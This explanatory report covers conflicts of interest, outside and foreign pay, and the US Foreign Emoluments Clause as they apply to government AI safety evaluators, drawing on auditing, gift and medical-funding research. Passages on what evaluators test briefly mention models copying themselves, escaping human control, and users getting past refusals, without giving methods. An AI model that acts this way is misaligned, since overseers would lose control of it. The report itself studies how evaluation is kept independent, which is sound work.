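# Conflicts of interest and foreign funding of government AI safety evaluators

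## Government AI evaluators, who pays them and the rule against foreign payments

A government AI evaluator tests AI models for a state body, usually to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, or could escape the control of the people running it. Some evaluators are civil servants. Others are academics on loan, part-time consultants, visiting researchers or contractors, and many of these also receive money from a university, a company, a foundation or, in some cases, an institution that belongs to a foreign state. Governments recruit this way because few people have the skills, and most of those who do already work for universities or AI companies.

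Outside pay can give an evaluator a conflict of interest, which is a private interest or outside loyalty that could affect how someone does an official task. In the United States, the Constitution also restricts payments from foreign states. Its Foreign Emoluments Clause forbids holders of certain federal offices to accept gifts, emoluments (payments or other benefits, here chiefly pay for services), offices or titles from a foreign state without the consent of Congress. The Clause's drafters were thinking of ambassadors in 1787, and it is much less clear how it applies to a professor who tests language models for the government two days a week.

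### What evaluators do and what they see

The US testing centre, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), often begins testing models before the public can use them. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The centre's agreements with developers also cover tests after release and allow for work in classified settings, with staff from other agencies taking part.

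Developers frequently give testers versions of a model that lack some or all of its safeguards, the training and filters that make a commercial product refuse dangerous requests. Testers want these versions because a refusal hides what a model can do. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still be able to do so, and a determined user may get past the refusal.

The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, says it similarly studies how far models assist cyber attacks, whether they can copy themselves without human help, and how well their safeguards hold. It also reports "privileged access" to how companies develop their models. Evaluators at either organization therefore learn things that a rival company, an investor or a foreign intelligence service would pay to know.

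Nobody in the US government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to act on the American centre's findings, as the AI policy news site Transformer pointed out in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* in July 2026, and the British institute has no direct regulatory powers. The findings can still matter. Transformer noted that OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute in the documents they published with new models. Evaluations can also affect foreign developers. In July 2026 NIST (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which judged it potentially harder to hijack or trick than the other Chinese models of its kind in the comparison. Such findings can influence customers, so a government that wants its national companies to do well abroad has reason to care who writes the reports.

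### The bodies that employ them

The US centre has had three names in under three years. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (NIST, 2025). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI". Its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and looking for hidden backdoors in adversary countries' systems.

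The American centre is small. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer put its 2026 funding at about $15 million, which includes half of a $10 million government loan that the centre is spending over two years. Transformer reported that British funding was almost six times the American figure, and the loan explains the difference between the two ratios. It also reported that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

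The centre has also lacked settled leadership. The White House removed one director, Collin Burns, within days of his arrival in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's own director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026). The Commerce Department told Axios that it expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks, but there was still none in November.

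The UK AI Security Institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks with security implications. The institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, not counting its policy and operations teams. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), said in its annual report that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models (DSIT, 2026). In October 2026 the Treasury promised an additional £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), though the yearly increase depends on how many years the money has to last. Andy Burnham's new government decided to break up DSIT, and Computer Weekly reported that one member of the House of Lords asked for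 an assurance that the institute could keep up its momentum through the change.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, so its evaluations can form part of enforcement. The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so people with other employers can be involved here too.

### The centre and the White House

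During 2026 the American centre moved closer to the President's staff. An executive order of June 2 assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. Later that month Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House director of science and technology policy, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. He asked them to let publication continue as far as possible.

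In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration was planning to move three senior officials of the centre to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier. By November 8, two anonymous former officials had told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The evidence for the change thus comes from a handful of unnamed people, whose accounts are consistent except on whether the arrangement is a transfer or an informal request.

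Critics told the Associated Press they feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the White House could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, and a White House official had told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had prompted the move. This second view has some support. Transformer complained in July that the centre had played only a peripheral part when the administration restricted two Anthropic models and delayed one of OpenAI's.

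The Associated Press also wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but the halt was either partial or temporary. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out on July 17, after the reported order, and NIST's news list in mid-November included a guide, issued under the centre's new name, on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation.

Pressure from the White House is not a conflict of interest in the sense used here, because it comes down the evaluator's own chain of command and need not involve any private interest or outside loyalty. But if it leads a testing body to publish less, outsiders are less able to check the body's judgements, and it matters more who the evaluators are and who else pays them.

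### Ways of working for an evaluating body

Who pays an evaluator's salary depends largely on the legal form of the job. In the US, NIST's December 2025 notice, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, lists federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profit organisations. In Britain, DSIT described an exchange programme for outside experts and a new unit that recruits leading AI specialists into government.

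| Form of work | What it is | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | A regular government post | The government; outside work may bring in more |
| Special government employee (US) | Temporary duties on no more than 130 days in any 365 | The government for those days, or nobody; a main employer for the rest of the year |
| Secondee | A temporary posting from another body; in the US often an "IPA assignment", after the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 | The home employer, the government, or both |
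| Guest researcher | A visitor who works in the government's laboratory without joining its staff | Usually the home institution or a fellowship |
| Contractor | A person or firm that sells a service to the evaluating body | The government pays the firm, which pays the individual and may have other clients |
| Advisory board member | An outside expert who gives advice from time to time | Often a small fee or nothing; the main income comes from elsewhere |

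A full-time employee may have no other income, but most other evaluators have a second source of money by design. For example, a university lends a computer scientist to the government because she will return to her job there afterward.

Past jobs can also create conflicts of interest. The British institute's chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist and research director have, between them, led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and its chair is a technology investor. The institute presents these careers as a strength, which is reasonable, since it would struggle to test AI companies' products without people who understand how the companies work. A former job doesn't by itself give someone a continuing financial interest in the company, but keeping shares, or a right to receive them later, does.

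### Conflict of interest, bias and the look of bias

Suppose an evaluator owns shares in a developer and her agency asks her to test its new model. The model half-succeeds at a hacking task, and she has to decide whether to record a success. If she records a failure because a success would hurt the share price, she shows actual bias. If she owns the shares while making the decision, there is a risk of bias, and she has a conflict of interest even if she scores the task honestly. If she sold all her shares a month before the test, but outsiders know about the shares and not the sale, there is an appearance of bias because people will doubt the result even though she no longer has a financial stake in it.

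Each of these requires a different kind of proof. To show actual bias, someone has to show why an evaluator made a particular judgement, and she may not know that herself. A brokerage statement can show a risk of bias. An appearance of bias depends on what a sensible outsider would think, and more information can remove it. An evaluator can also be biased without a conflict of interest, for instance because she dislikes a company, and rules about money do not cover that.

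This is why most safeguards apply when there is a risk of bias, even if nobody has proved it. Proving actual bias would take a long time, particularly where the test results are confidential and nobody outside the agency can repeat the test. But such rules also restrict honest people, some of whom the agency badly needs.

### Three sources of outside money

The developer of the model being tested has the most direct interest in the result. A salary, a consulting fee, shares or a research grant from that developer gives the evaluator a reason to want the model to do well, while money from a competitor would be a reason to want it to do badly.

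A domestic funder that is not being evaluated, such as a foundation or an American university, usually has no stake in a particular score. It may still have views, for example that AI or its regulation is very dangerous, and an evaluator who hopes for another grant may lean towards them. One way to handle this is to disclose the funding, as the journalism publication Transformer did when its article mentioned an employee of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that was Transformer's main funder.

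A foreign state may care about the result of a single evaluation, as China might with a Chinese model, but it may equally want access, goodwill or early information about what American models can do. These aims are harder for outsiders to guess than a shareholder's. A payment can also belong to two of these groups if the foreign state owns the developer.

Ordinary US conflict-of-interest rules apply when an evaluator's private interest is linked to the official task, so the evaluator can often resolve a conflict by leaving one test to a colleague. The Foreign Emoluments Clause forbids an evaluator who holds a covered office to accept payment from a foreign state, even a friendly one, without the consent of Congress, regardless of what the evaluator is testing.

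### The Foreign Emoluments Clause

The Foreign Emoluments Clause is in Article I, Section 9 of the US Constitution. It applies to anyone who holds an "Office of Profit or Trust" under the United States, which may not include every federal position. Unless Congress consents, such a person must refuse every gift, emolument, office or title offered by a "King, Prince, or foreign State".

The rule against foreign payments grew out of concern about diplomatic gifts. European courts customarily gave departing envoys jewels, plate or money, and the Dutch Republic barred its own ministers from accepting them in 1651, according to *The Emoluments Clauses and the Presidency*, a 2019 Congressional Research Service study. The Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, contained a similar ban. It soon caused difficulty when the King of France gave Benjamin Franklin an opulent snuff box.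 Refusing it might have offended an ally and keeping it might have looked corrupt, so Franklin asked Congress for permission to keep it, and Congress agreed. At the Constitutional Convention, Charles Pinckney proposed what is now the Foreign Emoluments Clause, arguing that American diplomats and other officers had to stay independent of "external influence". The delegates approved it unanimously.

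The Clause works by publicity as much as by prohibition, because an officer who wants to keep a foreign benefit has to ask Congress openly. Congress can refuse without accusing the officer of wrongdoing. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *The Text and History of the Foreign Emoluments Clause* describes such a refusal in 1798. Thomas Pinckney, a returning envoy, had declined the customary presents from the kings of England and Spain and taken the matter to Congress. The Senate consented, but the House refused, then passed a resolution explaining that it had acted on general policy and meant nothing personal. Congress has also consented in advance to whole classes of benefits, such as the foreign gifts of minimal value that a 1966 law lets federal employees keep.

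Lawyers disagree about what the word "emolument" covers. On a narrow reading, it means pay for personal services as an officer or employee, which excludes ordinary business deals. The broad reading, which the Constitutional Accountability Center (a legal advocacy group) defends, covers any profit, gain or advantage. Two federal district courts took the broad view in lawsuits against President Trump, but the Supreme Court ordered the last of the cases dismissed as moot in January 2021, leaving no final ruling on the point. The dispute matters less to most evaluators than to a president who owns hotels, because a salary from a foreign state is an emolument on either reading. The readings differ on payments such as rent, or the profit from selling software to a foreign ministry at the market price.

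Because the courts have said so little about the Clause, the working law comes largely from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on legal questions. OLC answers these questions in written opinions, often after an agency asks about a particular person or payment. The Congressional Research Service notes that these opinions are generally considered binding within the executive branch. They do not bind Congress or the courts. In practice, an ethics lawyer at NIST follows them when deciding whether a new consultant may keep a foreign fee. Neither the Clause nor OLC's opinions apply in London or Brussels, where evaluators answer to ordinary staff rules and the terms of their contracts.

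OLC has read the Clause's purpose broadly. In a 1986 opinion about a part-time consultant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, it borrowed a 1902 Attorney General's words to describe the Clause as aimed at "every kind of influence by foreign governments" on US officers. In a 1994 opinion about government employees who took work at foreign public universities, it called the Clause's language "both sweeping and unqualified". OLC appears to have published nothing on people who test AI models, so anyone applying the Clause to them has to argue by analogy, and these two opinions are the natural starting points.

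## How payment and selection affect an evaluator's judgement

A payer can influence an evaluator without offering a bribe or asking for anything. The evaluator may hope for more work or feel grateful for past work, and these feelings can affect the many small decisions involved in testing a model. Researchers have measured this influence among pollution auditors, laboratory subjects and medical researchers. In nearly all of their evidence, the payer had a stake in the result, so it applies more directly to an evaluator funded by an AI developer than to one funded by a foreign state.

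### Influence without a bribe

Suppose a computer scientist spends two days a week testing, for her government, whether a new model can break into computer networks. The model's developer has hired her as a consultant before, and she hopes it will again. The model fails a task nine times and succeeds on the tenth attempt. She could treat the success as a fluke or as proof that the model has the ability, and her hope for another contract gives her a reason to call it a fluke. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists reliance on regular contracts from one AI company among the threats to an assessor's independence, along with shares in the company and the prospect of a job there.

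Gratitude can also make an evaluator lenient, even when she expects nothing more from the developer. If the developer once paid for her doctoral students, she may give its model the benefit of the doubt even though she plans to retire next year.

An evaluator can also affect the result before the test begins by choosing what to test. If the model is good at finding flaws in software but bad at moving through a network unnoticed, a test made up mostly of network tasks will make it look harmless. A test that gives the model few attempts or poor tools will do the same, and every score in the report could still be accurate.

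The evaluator also chooses how to word the report. If a model completed three of ten simulated attacks, she can write that it "showed limited and inconsistent ability" or that it "can carry out some attacks without human help". Both descriptions are true, but a minister who reads only the summary will get a different impression from each. If the evaluator notices during the hacking test that the model gives unusually good advice on growing a pathogen, she can also leave this out on the ground that nobody asked her about biology.

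Finally, the evaluator can leak information without leaving any trace in her scores. She might tell a friend at the developer which tasks the government uses, so that the company can prepare the next model for them, or tell a foreign official which of the model's safeguards failed.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, disclosed that its access to unreleased models and its use of companies' products without paying for all the computing power "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). METR added that it takes no other payment from the companies or their employees. NPR also reported that the consulting firm Accenture agreed in September 2026 to place evaluators inside Anthropic while another part of Accenture was helping Anthropic sell AI tools to firms.

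Companies can narrow a test without paying anyone, because they control access to the model. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, reported that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. It reduced the scope of its assessment and in the end got only four days. A voluntary standard that several evaluating organisations have adopted describes at least 20 days as often necessary. These disclosures are evidence of incentives and poor working conditions, but they don't show that any evaluator changed a finding. To see whether evaluators do so, one has to look at fields where somebody can check the answer.

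### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, factories there that were likely to pollute heavily had had to hire an auditor. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured its emissions and reported to the regulator.

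The system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

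The economists studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half to a reformed system and left the rest under the old one.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned auditors at random |
| Payment | The plant paid, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
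| Checks | The regulator reviewed reports mostly as a formality | Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges' |

Late in the second year, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the economists compare the auditors' reports with the pollution coming out of the chimneys and pipes.

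Under the old system, the auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. The auditors' readings were also clustered just under the limit, with 73% falling between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. An auditor who makes up a reading has good reason to choose one that passes without standing out. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

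In the reformed system, auditors were about 80% less likely to give a false pass, which brings the share of false passes down to roughly 5%. Some auditors evidently still made up figures, since 39% of their particle readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

The plants responded by cutting their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, though a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that estimate. Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit. In the United States, an honest report on an AI model does not expose its developer to such penalties.

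In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when they were working under the reformed system. This suggests that the reform did more than attract more honest auditors, since the same firms reported differently depending on who had hired them and who might check. However, when the economists compared these firms' readings directly with the colleges', the improvement was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12), perhaps because they had only about 1,100 such readings, compared with 13,000 in the full set of reports.

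### Whether the choice of auditor mattered by itself

The experiment doesn't show that stopping plants from choosing their auditors is enough to make the auditors report truthfully, because every plant in the reformed system got all the changes at once. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some of the changes would have worked alone.

They reason that random assignment, higher fees and checks depend on each other. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. A higher fee does little good without checks, because an auditor can pocket the extra money or hand some of it back to the plant. Checks are weak if plants choose their own auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business.

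The economists found some evidence about two parts of the reform. When the accuracy bonus began at the start of the second year, the pollution reported by auditors in the reformed system suddenly rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. The bonus is the obvious explanation, but the economists had not randomised its timing, and something else might have changed that January. They also found tentative signs that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after a recent check on their work, which suggests that the fear of being caught has an effect of its own. Neither finding isolates the effect of taking the choice of auditor away from the plant.

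The experiment supports a combination of safeguards in which the party under test neither chooses nor pays the tester, and somebody else repeats part of the work. Even then, the benefits may not last. The economists had followed the auditors for only two years, and they noted that the people doing the checks might eventually start colluding with the auditors. They also warned that the results might not apply in other industries or countries.

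### Gifts to people on fixed pay

Auditors in Gujarat lost business if they displeased a plant. A civil servant's salary does not depend on pleasing the company whose model she tests, but *You Owe Me* (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2017) describes laboratory experiments that cast doubt on whether this is enough to keep her judgement independent.

In each round, one student, the decision maker, had to buy one of two products for another student, the client. Each product was a lottery with two equally likely payouts. The decision maker earned 20 tokens whichever product she chose, while the seller of the chosen product earned 16 and the other seller earned nothing. One of the sellers could send her a gift worth two tokens before anyone had seen the products, so the gift carried no information about their quality. The players were anonymous and changed partners after every round, and the sellers never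 found out which product she had picked, so nobody could reward her afterwards for returning the favour.

*You Owe Me*, a 2012 working paper by Malmendier and Schmidt, reports an earlier version of their study, with 356 participants. Decision makers chose a seller's product 34% of the time when no gifts were possible, 68% when the seller had sent them a gift, and 21% when the seller could have sent one but kept it. In some rounds, the seller's product was so much worse that no sensible buyer would want it. Almost half of the decision makers who had received a gift still bought it, compared with fewer than 10% when gifts were impossible.

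The final study was larger, with 740 students according to the American Economic Association's *You Owe Me* (2017), and showed the same pattern. According to Malmendier and Schmidt's online appendix to *You Owe Me*, a gift had an effect of about 29 percentage points in the giver's favour, and withholding one had an effect of about 15 points against the person who withheld it.

Several details give reason to doubt professional detachment. The recipients understood why they had received a gift. They judged fairly accurately how often their own choices had matched the client's wishes, yet they believed that gifts swayed other people more than themselves. The effect was weaker when decision makers were buying for themselves, and it disappeared if the giver's product was also much worse. They were more willing to repay a favour when someone else bore the loss, and an evaluator is in the same position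 when the public bears the consequences of its mistakes.

Malmendier and Schmidt also found that a gift three times as large had less influence, with 50% of recipients favouring the giver. They suggest that people expect a seller to send a gift that benefits them so much, and so feel less obliged to repay it. Telling the client about the gift made little difference.

For AI evaluators, this means that small favours such as dinners, conference trips and free computing time deserve attention. And if four developers give a testing team generous early access and a fifth does not, the team may judge the fifth developer's model more harshly without noticing. But the decision makers in the experiment were students who earned about €12.50 for an hour in a laboratory, with no colleagues to review their choices and no reputation to lose. A government evaluator normally has both, so it is hard to say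 how much of the effect would remain.

### Company money in medical research

Medicine offers evidence about experts doing their real jobs, though the comparison is less controlled. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

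Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked. If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 64 of every 100 company-funded ones would. Company-funded studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on side effects, too few to detect a difference.

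The usual signs of careless or dishonest research did not explain the gap. The company-funded studies were no worse than the others on most standard measures, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. TranspariMED (2017), a campaign for openness in medical research, reports that the reviewers named the framing of questions and the selective reporting of good results as common ways for funders to influence findings. In a model test, the equivalents would be choosing the tasks and leaving out bad results. The reviewers offered this as an explanation and did not measure it, and their own ratings showed no more selective reporting in company-funded studies than in others.

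Part of the gap may also have an innocent explanation. If companies pay for large trials only when earlier research suggests they will succeed, their trials would succeed more often even if everyone involved were scrupulous. That would not explain the reviewers' other finding that the written conclusions of company-funded studies agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). This looks more like the softer wording described above.

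Newer figures show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reported results favouring the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92%) and in 85 of 106 funded partly by industry (80%). Because both groups had industry money and highly cited trials are unusual, these figures are weak evidence of how independent researchers would have judged the same drugs.

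### Applying the evidence to developers' money

An evaluator with a contract from the developer whose model she tests is in a similar position to an auditor under Gujarat's old system or a company-funded trial researcher, and she is probably no less susceptible than they were. Government testing bodies already avoid part of the problem because the state pays its evaluators' salaries and can decide who tests which model without asking the developer. Those are two of the four changes made in Gujarat, and an evaluator's private income from the developer would partly undo them.

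AI tests are harder to repeat than the chimney measurements in Gujarat, because their results depend on the wording of the questions, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results mean much outside the specific test setting. Two honest evaluators could therefore reach different results, so a gap between them would be weaker evidence of bias than it was in Gujarat. A second evaluator could at least re-grade a random sample of recorded tests, which would catch generous scoring but not a lenient choice of tasks.

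Koivula and Tlaie have proposed an arrangement similar to Gujarat's for private assessors. AI companies would pay perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest companies. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and rotate those who work with a single company. They mention the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person has to approve important work, but they do not include unannounced re-testing or pay for accuracy. The Gujarat results therefore only partly support their proposal.

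### An official with a foreign state's salary

The evidence applies less well to an evaluator who has no connection with any developer, such as a part-time US government consultant who tests an American company's model and teaches every summer at a university owned by a foreign state.

The plants wanted to pass, the sellers wanted a sale and the drug companies wanted a success. If a foreign state has no preferred result, its money gives the evaluator no reason to bias the score. The state is more like those businesses when the model comes from one of its own companies or from a competitor of one, because it may then prefer a particular result.

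The gift experiments are closest to her situation because the decision makers also had a fixed wage and received something extra from an outsider, but that outsider had a product in the contest. Her summer salary is also payment for teaching, which she may reasonably feel she has earned, and the finding that larger gifts had less effect suggests that people feel less indebted for money they expected. However, Malmendier and Schmidt deliberately removed any prospect of future rewards from their experiment, whereas the university decides every spring whether to invite her back.

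The foreign state could reward the evaluator for helpful work only if it knew what she had done. A Gujarat plant received a copy of its audit report, so it could see whether the auditor had been lenient. The foreign state would learn the results of a confidential model test only if she or someone else passed them on. Leaks are therefore the larger danger in her case, and none of these studies measured them. Re-measurement, which probably accounted for much of the improvement in the Gujarat audits, would not protect against leaks, because an evaluator can score a test accurately and still leak its contents.

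Who chose the evaluator should still matter. The Gujarat plants had power over their auditors because they could hire lenient ones and drop strict ones. A foreign ministry that offers an evaluator a post after learning about her government work has similar power, and she will probably guess why it is interested in her. If university colleagues hired her ten years earlier for her work in statistics, and the ministry has no say in whether she stays, it has much less power over her. Who chose the expert also matters under US law on foreign payments, though for different reasons. The effect on her behaviour, however, is inferred from how the auditors' incentives worked, and the experiment did not test it.

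## Which evaluators hold an office covered by the US rule

Under the Foreign Emoluments Clause, an evaluator needs Congress's consent to accept pay from a foreign state only if she holds an "Office of Profit or Trust" under the United States. Other ethics rules may restrict her foreign pay even if she doesn't. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) has used two definitions of such an office and has declined to choose between them. Hardly anyone who only tests AI models holds one under the narrower definition, but full-time evaluators probably do under the wider one, and some part-time evaluators might.

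### Officers only, or a wider class

The phrase "Office of Profit or Trust" comes from English law. According to OLC's *Application of the Emoluments Clause to a Member of the President's Council* (2005), an English office of profit carried a salary, and its holder could leave it to his heirs, pay a deputy to do the work, or sometimes sell it. The holder of an office of trust could do none of these, because the work required judgement and skill. Americans rejected inherited offices, and "profit" came to mean paid posts and "trust" posts with important duties, which may be unpaid.

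OLC concluded that these words could only narrow the Clause, so someone who holds no public office falls outside it. It found a hint of this in the drafting of the Articles of Confederation. A July 1776 draft would have barred "any Servant or Servants of the United States" from taking foreign presents, but by late August the drafters had changed the ban to cover people holding an office of profit or trust.

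Under the officers-only approach, the word "office" means the same as in the Appointments Clause, which sets out how the government must appoint "Officers of the United States". OLC's *The Test for Determining "Officer" Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025) gives the current test, from a 2018 Supreme Court decision. An officer must hold a continuing position within the federal government and exercise "significant authority" under its laws. The judges who decide cases inside the Securities and Exchange Commission meet this test. Ordinary federal agents, and the lawyers who help senior officials bring lawsuits, do not, because the legal power belongs to their superiors.

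The multi-factor approach covers more people. In *Application of Emoluments Clause to Part-Time Consultant for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1986), OLC defended a wider reading by arguing that the Appointments Clause and the Emoluments Clause have different purposes. The Appointments Clause concerns the separation of powers, so it needs to cover only people with significant power. The Emoluments Clause is meant to prevent corruption, and a foreign government can corrupt a junior official as well as a senior one. OLC added that when Congress passed its 1966 law on foreign gifts, it had assumed that any government employee needed congressional consent to keep such a gift.

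In OLC's *Special Government Employee Serving as Paid Consultant to Saudi Company* (2016), the office listed the factors it had considered over the years. It gives more weight to whether a person:

- exercises the kind of discretion and authority that goes with an office
- supervises other federal employees
- has continuing and permanent duties
- receives federal pay

It gives less weight to whether the person has a security clearance or access to classified information, must follow federal conflict-of-interest rules, or has taken an oath of office. No factor is decisive by itself.

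OLC has moved back and forth between the approaches. Before 1982, it mostly used the officers-only approach. In 1982 it suggested that every federal employee held a covered office. It later retreated from that view, and in 2005 and 2007 it came close to restoring the officers-only approach. In 2010 and 2016 it left the choice open because the people concerned fell outside the Clause under either approach. The 2025 opinion also leaves it open, in a footnote.

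The 2025 footnote changed less than Tillman (2025) suggests in *Biden Office of Legal Counsel Departs From Obama-Era opinions*, a blog post written with Josh Blackman. The two law professors treat the footnote as a break with the Obama years, when OLC supposedly regarded the two kinds of office as the same. They prefer the view of the Reagan-era opinions that the two are different. But the 2010 passage they quote is OLC's summary of its opinions from 2005 and 2007, and OLC went on to say that it did not need to rely on them. In 2016, when Obama was still president, OLC expressly declined to decide whether the two kinds of office are the same.

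The officers-only approach also covers fewer people than it once did, because lawyers now define "officer" more narrowly. In 1909 the Attorney General decided that a Post Office clerk was an officer, so the Emoluments Clause applied to an insignia the German Emperor wanted to give him. A clerk would be unlikely to pass the 2025 test. If OLC applied that test strictly to the Clause, the Clause would no longer stop most civil servants from taking a foreign salary. The size of that change is a reason to doubt that OLC would combine the two definitions. Its 2005 and 2007 opinions exempted part-time advisers, not full-time staff.

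### The nuclear consultant and the Commerce adviser

The 1986 opinion concerned a part-time consultant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who had a chance to work for an American company on a contract with the government of Taiwan. Taiwan's government had to approve his participation. In March 1985 OLC told the Commission that this was a difficult constitutional question but suggested that he decline, and its written opinion confirmed the advice.

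OLC knew little about Mr. A's daily work, so it judged the importance of his job from how the Commission treated him. The Commission had selected him for his expertise and kept him on call, sometimes for urgent questions. OLC concluded that the government had placed great trust in him and expected his "undivided loyalty".

The employee in the 2016 opinion, a lawyer and scholar of Sharia law, worked for the Commerce Department, which also houses the American AI testing centre. He helped Middle Eastern countries reform their commercial laws, for example by checking whether a proposed law fitted local customs. He wanted a second job as a paid consultant to a Saudi energy body. OLC concluded that he held no covered office under either approach, so it didn't have to decide whether the body was part of the Saudi state.

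| Factor | Nuclear consultant (1986) | Commerce adviser (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion and authority | OLC did not know his exact duties, but the Commission called his renewal "essential" to its mission | He gave advice, but could not make policy, negotiate for the United States or direct spending |
| Supervision of federal employees | OLC did not discuss it | None |
| Continuing duties | Part-time, but on call | A one-year contract, with assignments lasting from an hour to several days |
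| Federal pay | OLC did not discuss it | An hourly rate |
| Secrets | A security clearance and possible access to classified information | No access |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | He had to follow the Commission's rules and report changes in his private work or finances | He filed financial disclosure forms |
| Oath | Yes | Yes |

The facts explain some of the difference. Mr. A might have seen nuclear secrets, and the Commission could call on him at any time. The Commerce adviser saw no secrets and worked only when he had an assignment from his programme.

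But OLC had also changed its test since 1986, when it asked whether the job required undivided loyalty and based its answer largely on Mr. A's clearance, his oath and the conflict-of-interest rules he had to follow. By 2016 it was asking mainly how much authority a person had, and those three facts mattered less. It had already said in 2007 that the 1986 opinion was "no longer authoritative" to the extent that it conflicted with the newer view. If Mr. A asked the same question now, OLC might well tell him that he could take the job.

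OLC still holds to one part of its 1986 opinion, that special government employees are not automatically exempt from the rule. Mr. A belonged to this category, which Congress had created to make part-time experts easier to hire. Congress had also relaxed some conflict-of-interest rules for these employees, but OLC did not accept that it had consented by doing so to their working for foreign governments. In 2016 OLC repeated that special government employees are not automatically exempt, and added that they are not automatically covered either.

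### How OLC exempted advisory bodies

OLC's narrowing of the Clause is clearest in its opinions on advisory bodies. In 1991 it said that all members of federal advisory committees held covered offices. OLC's *Applicability of the Emoluments Clause to Non-Government Members of ACUS* (1993) applied this view to the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that recommends improvements to how other agencies work. The Conference has up to 101 members, many of them unpaid outsiders, typically practising lawyers and law professors.

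The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) held that members of the Administrative Conference of the United States from outside the government occupied an office of trust. It noted that Congress had created the Conference by statute and sometimes gave it specific tasks, and that the Conference's recommendations had significantly affected the government. These members could also count as special government employees under the Conference's rules.

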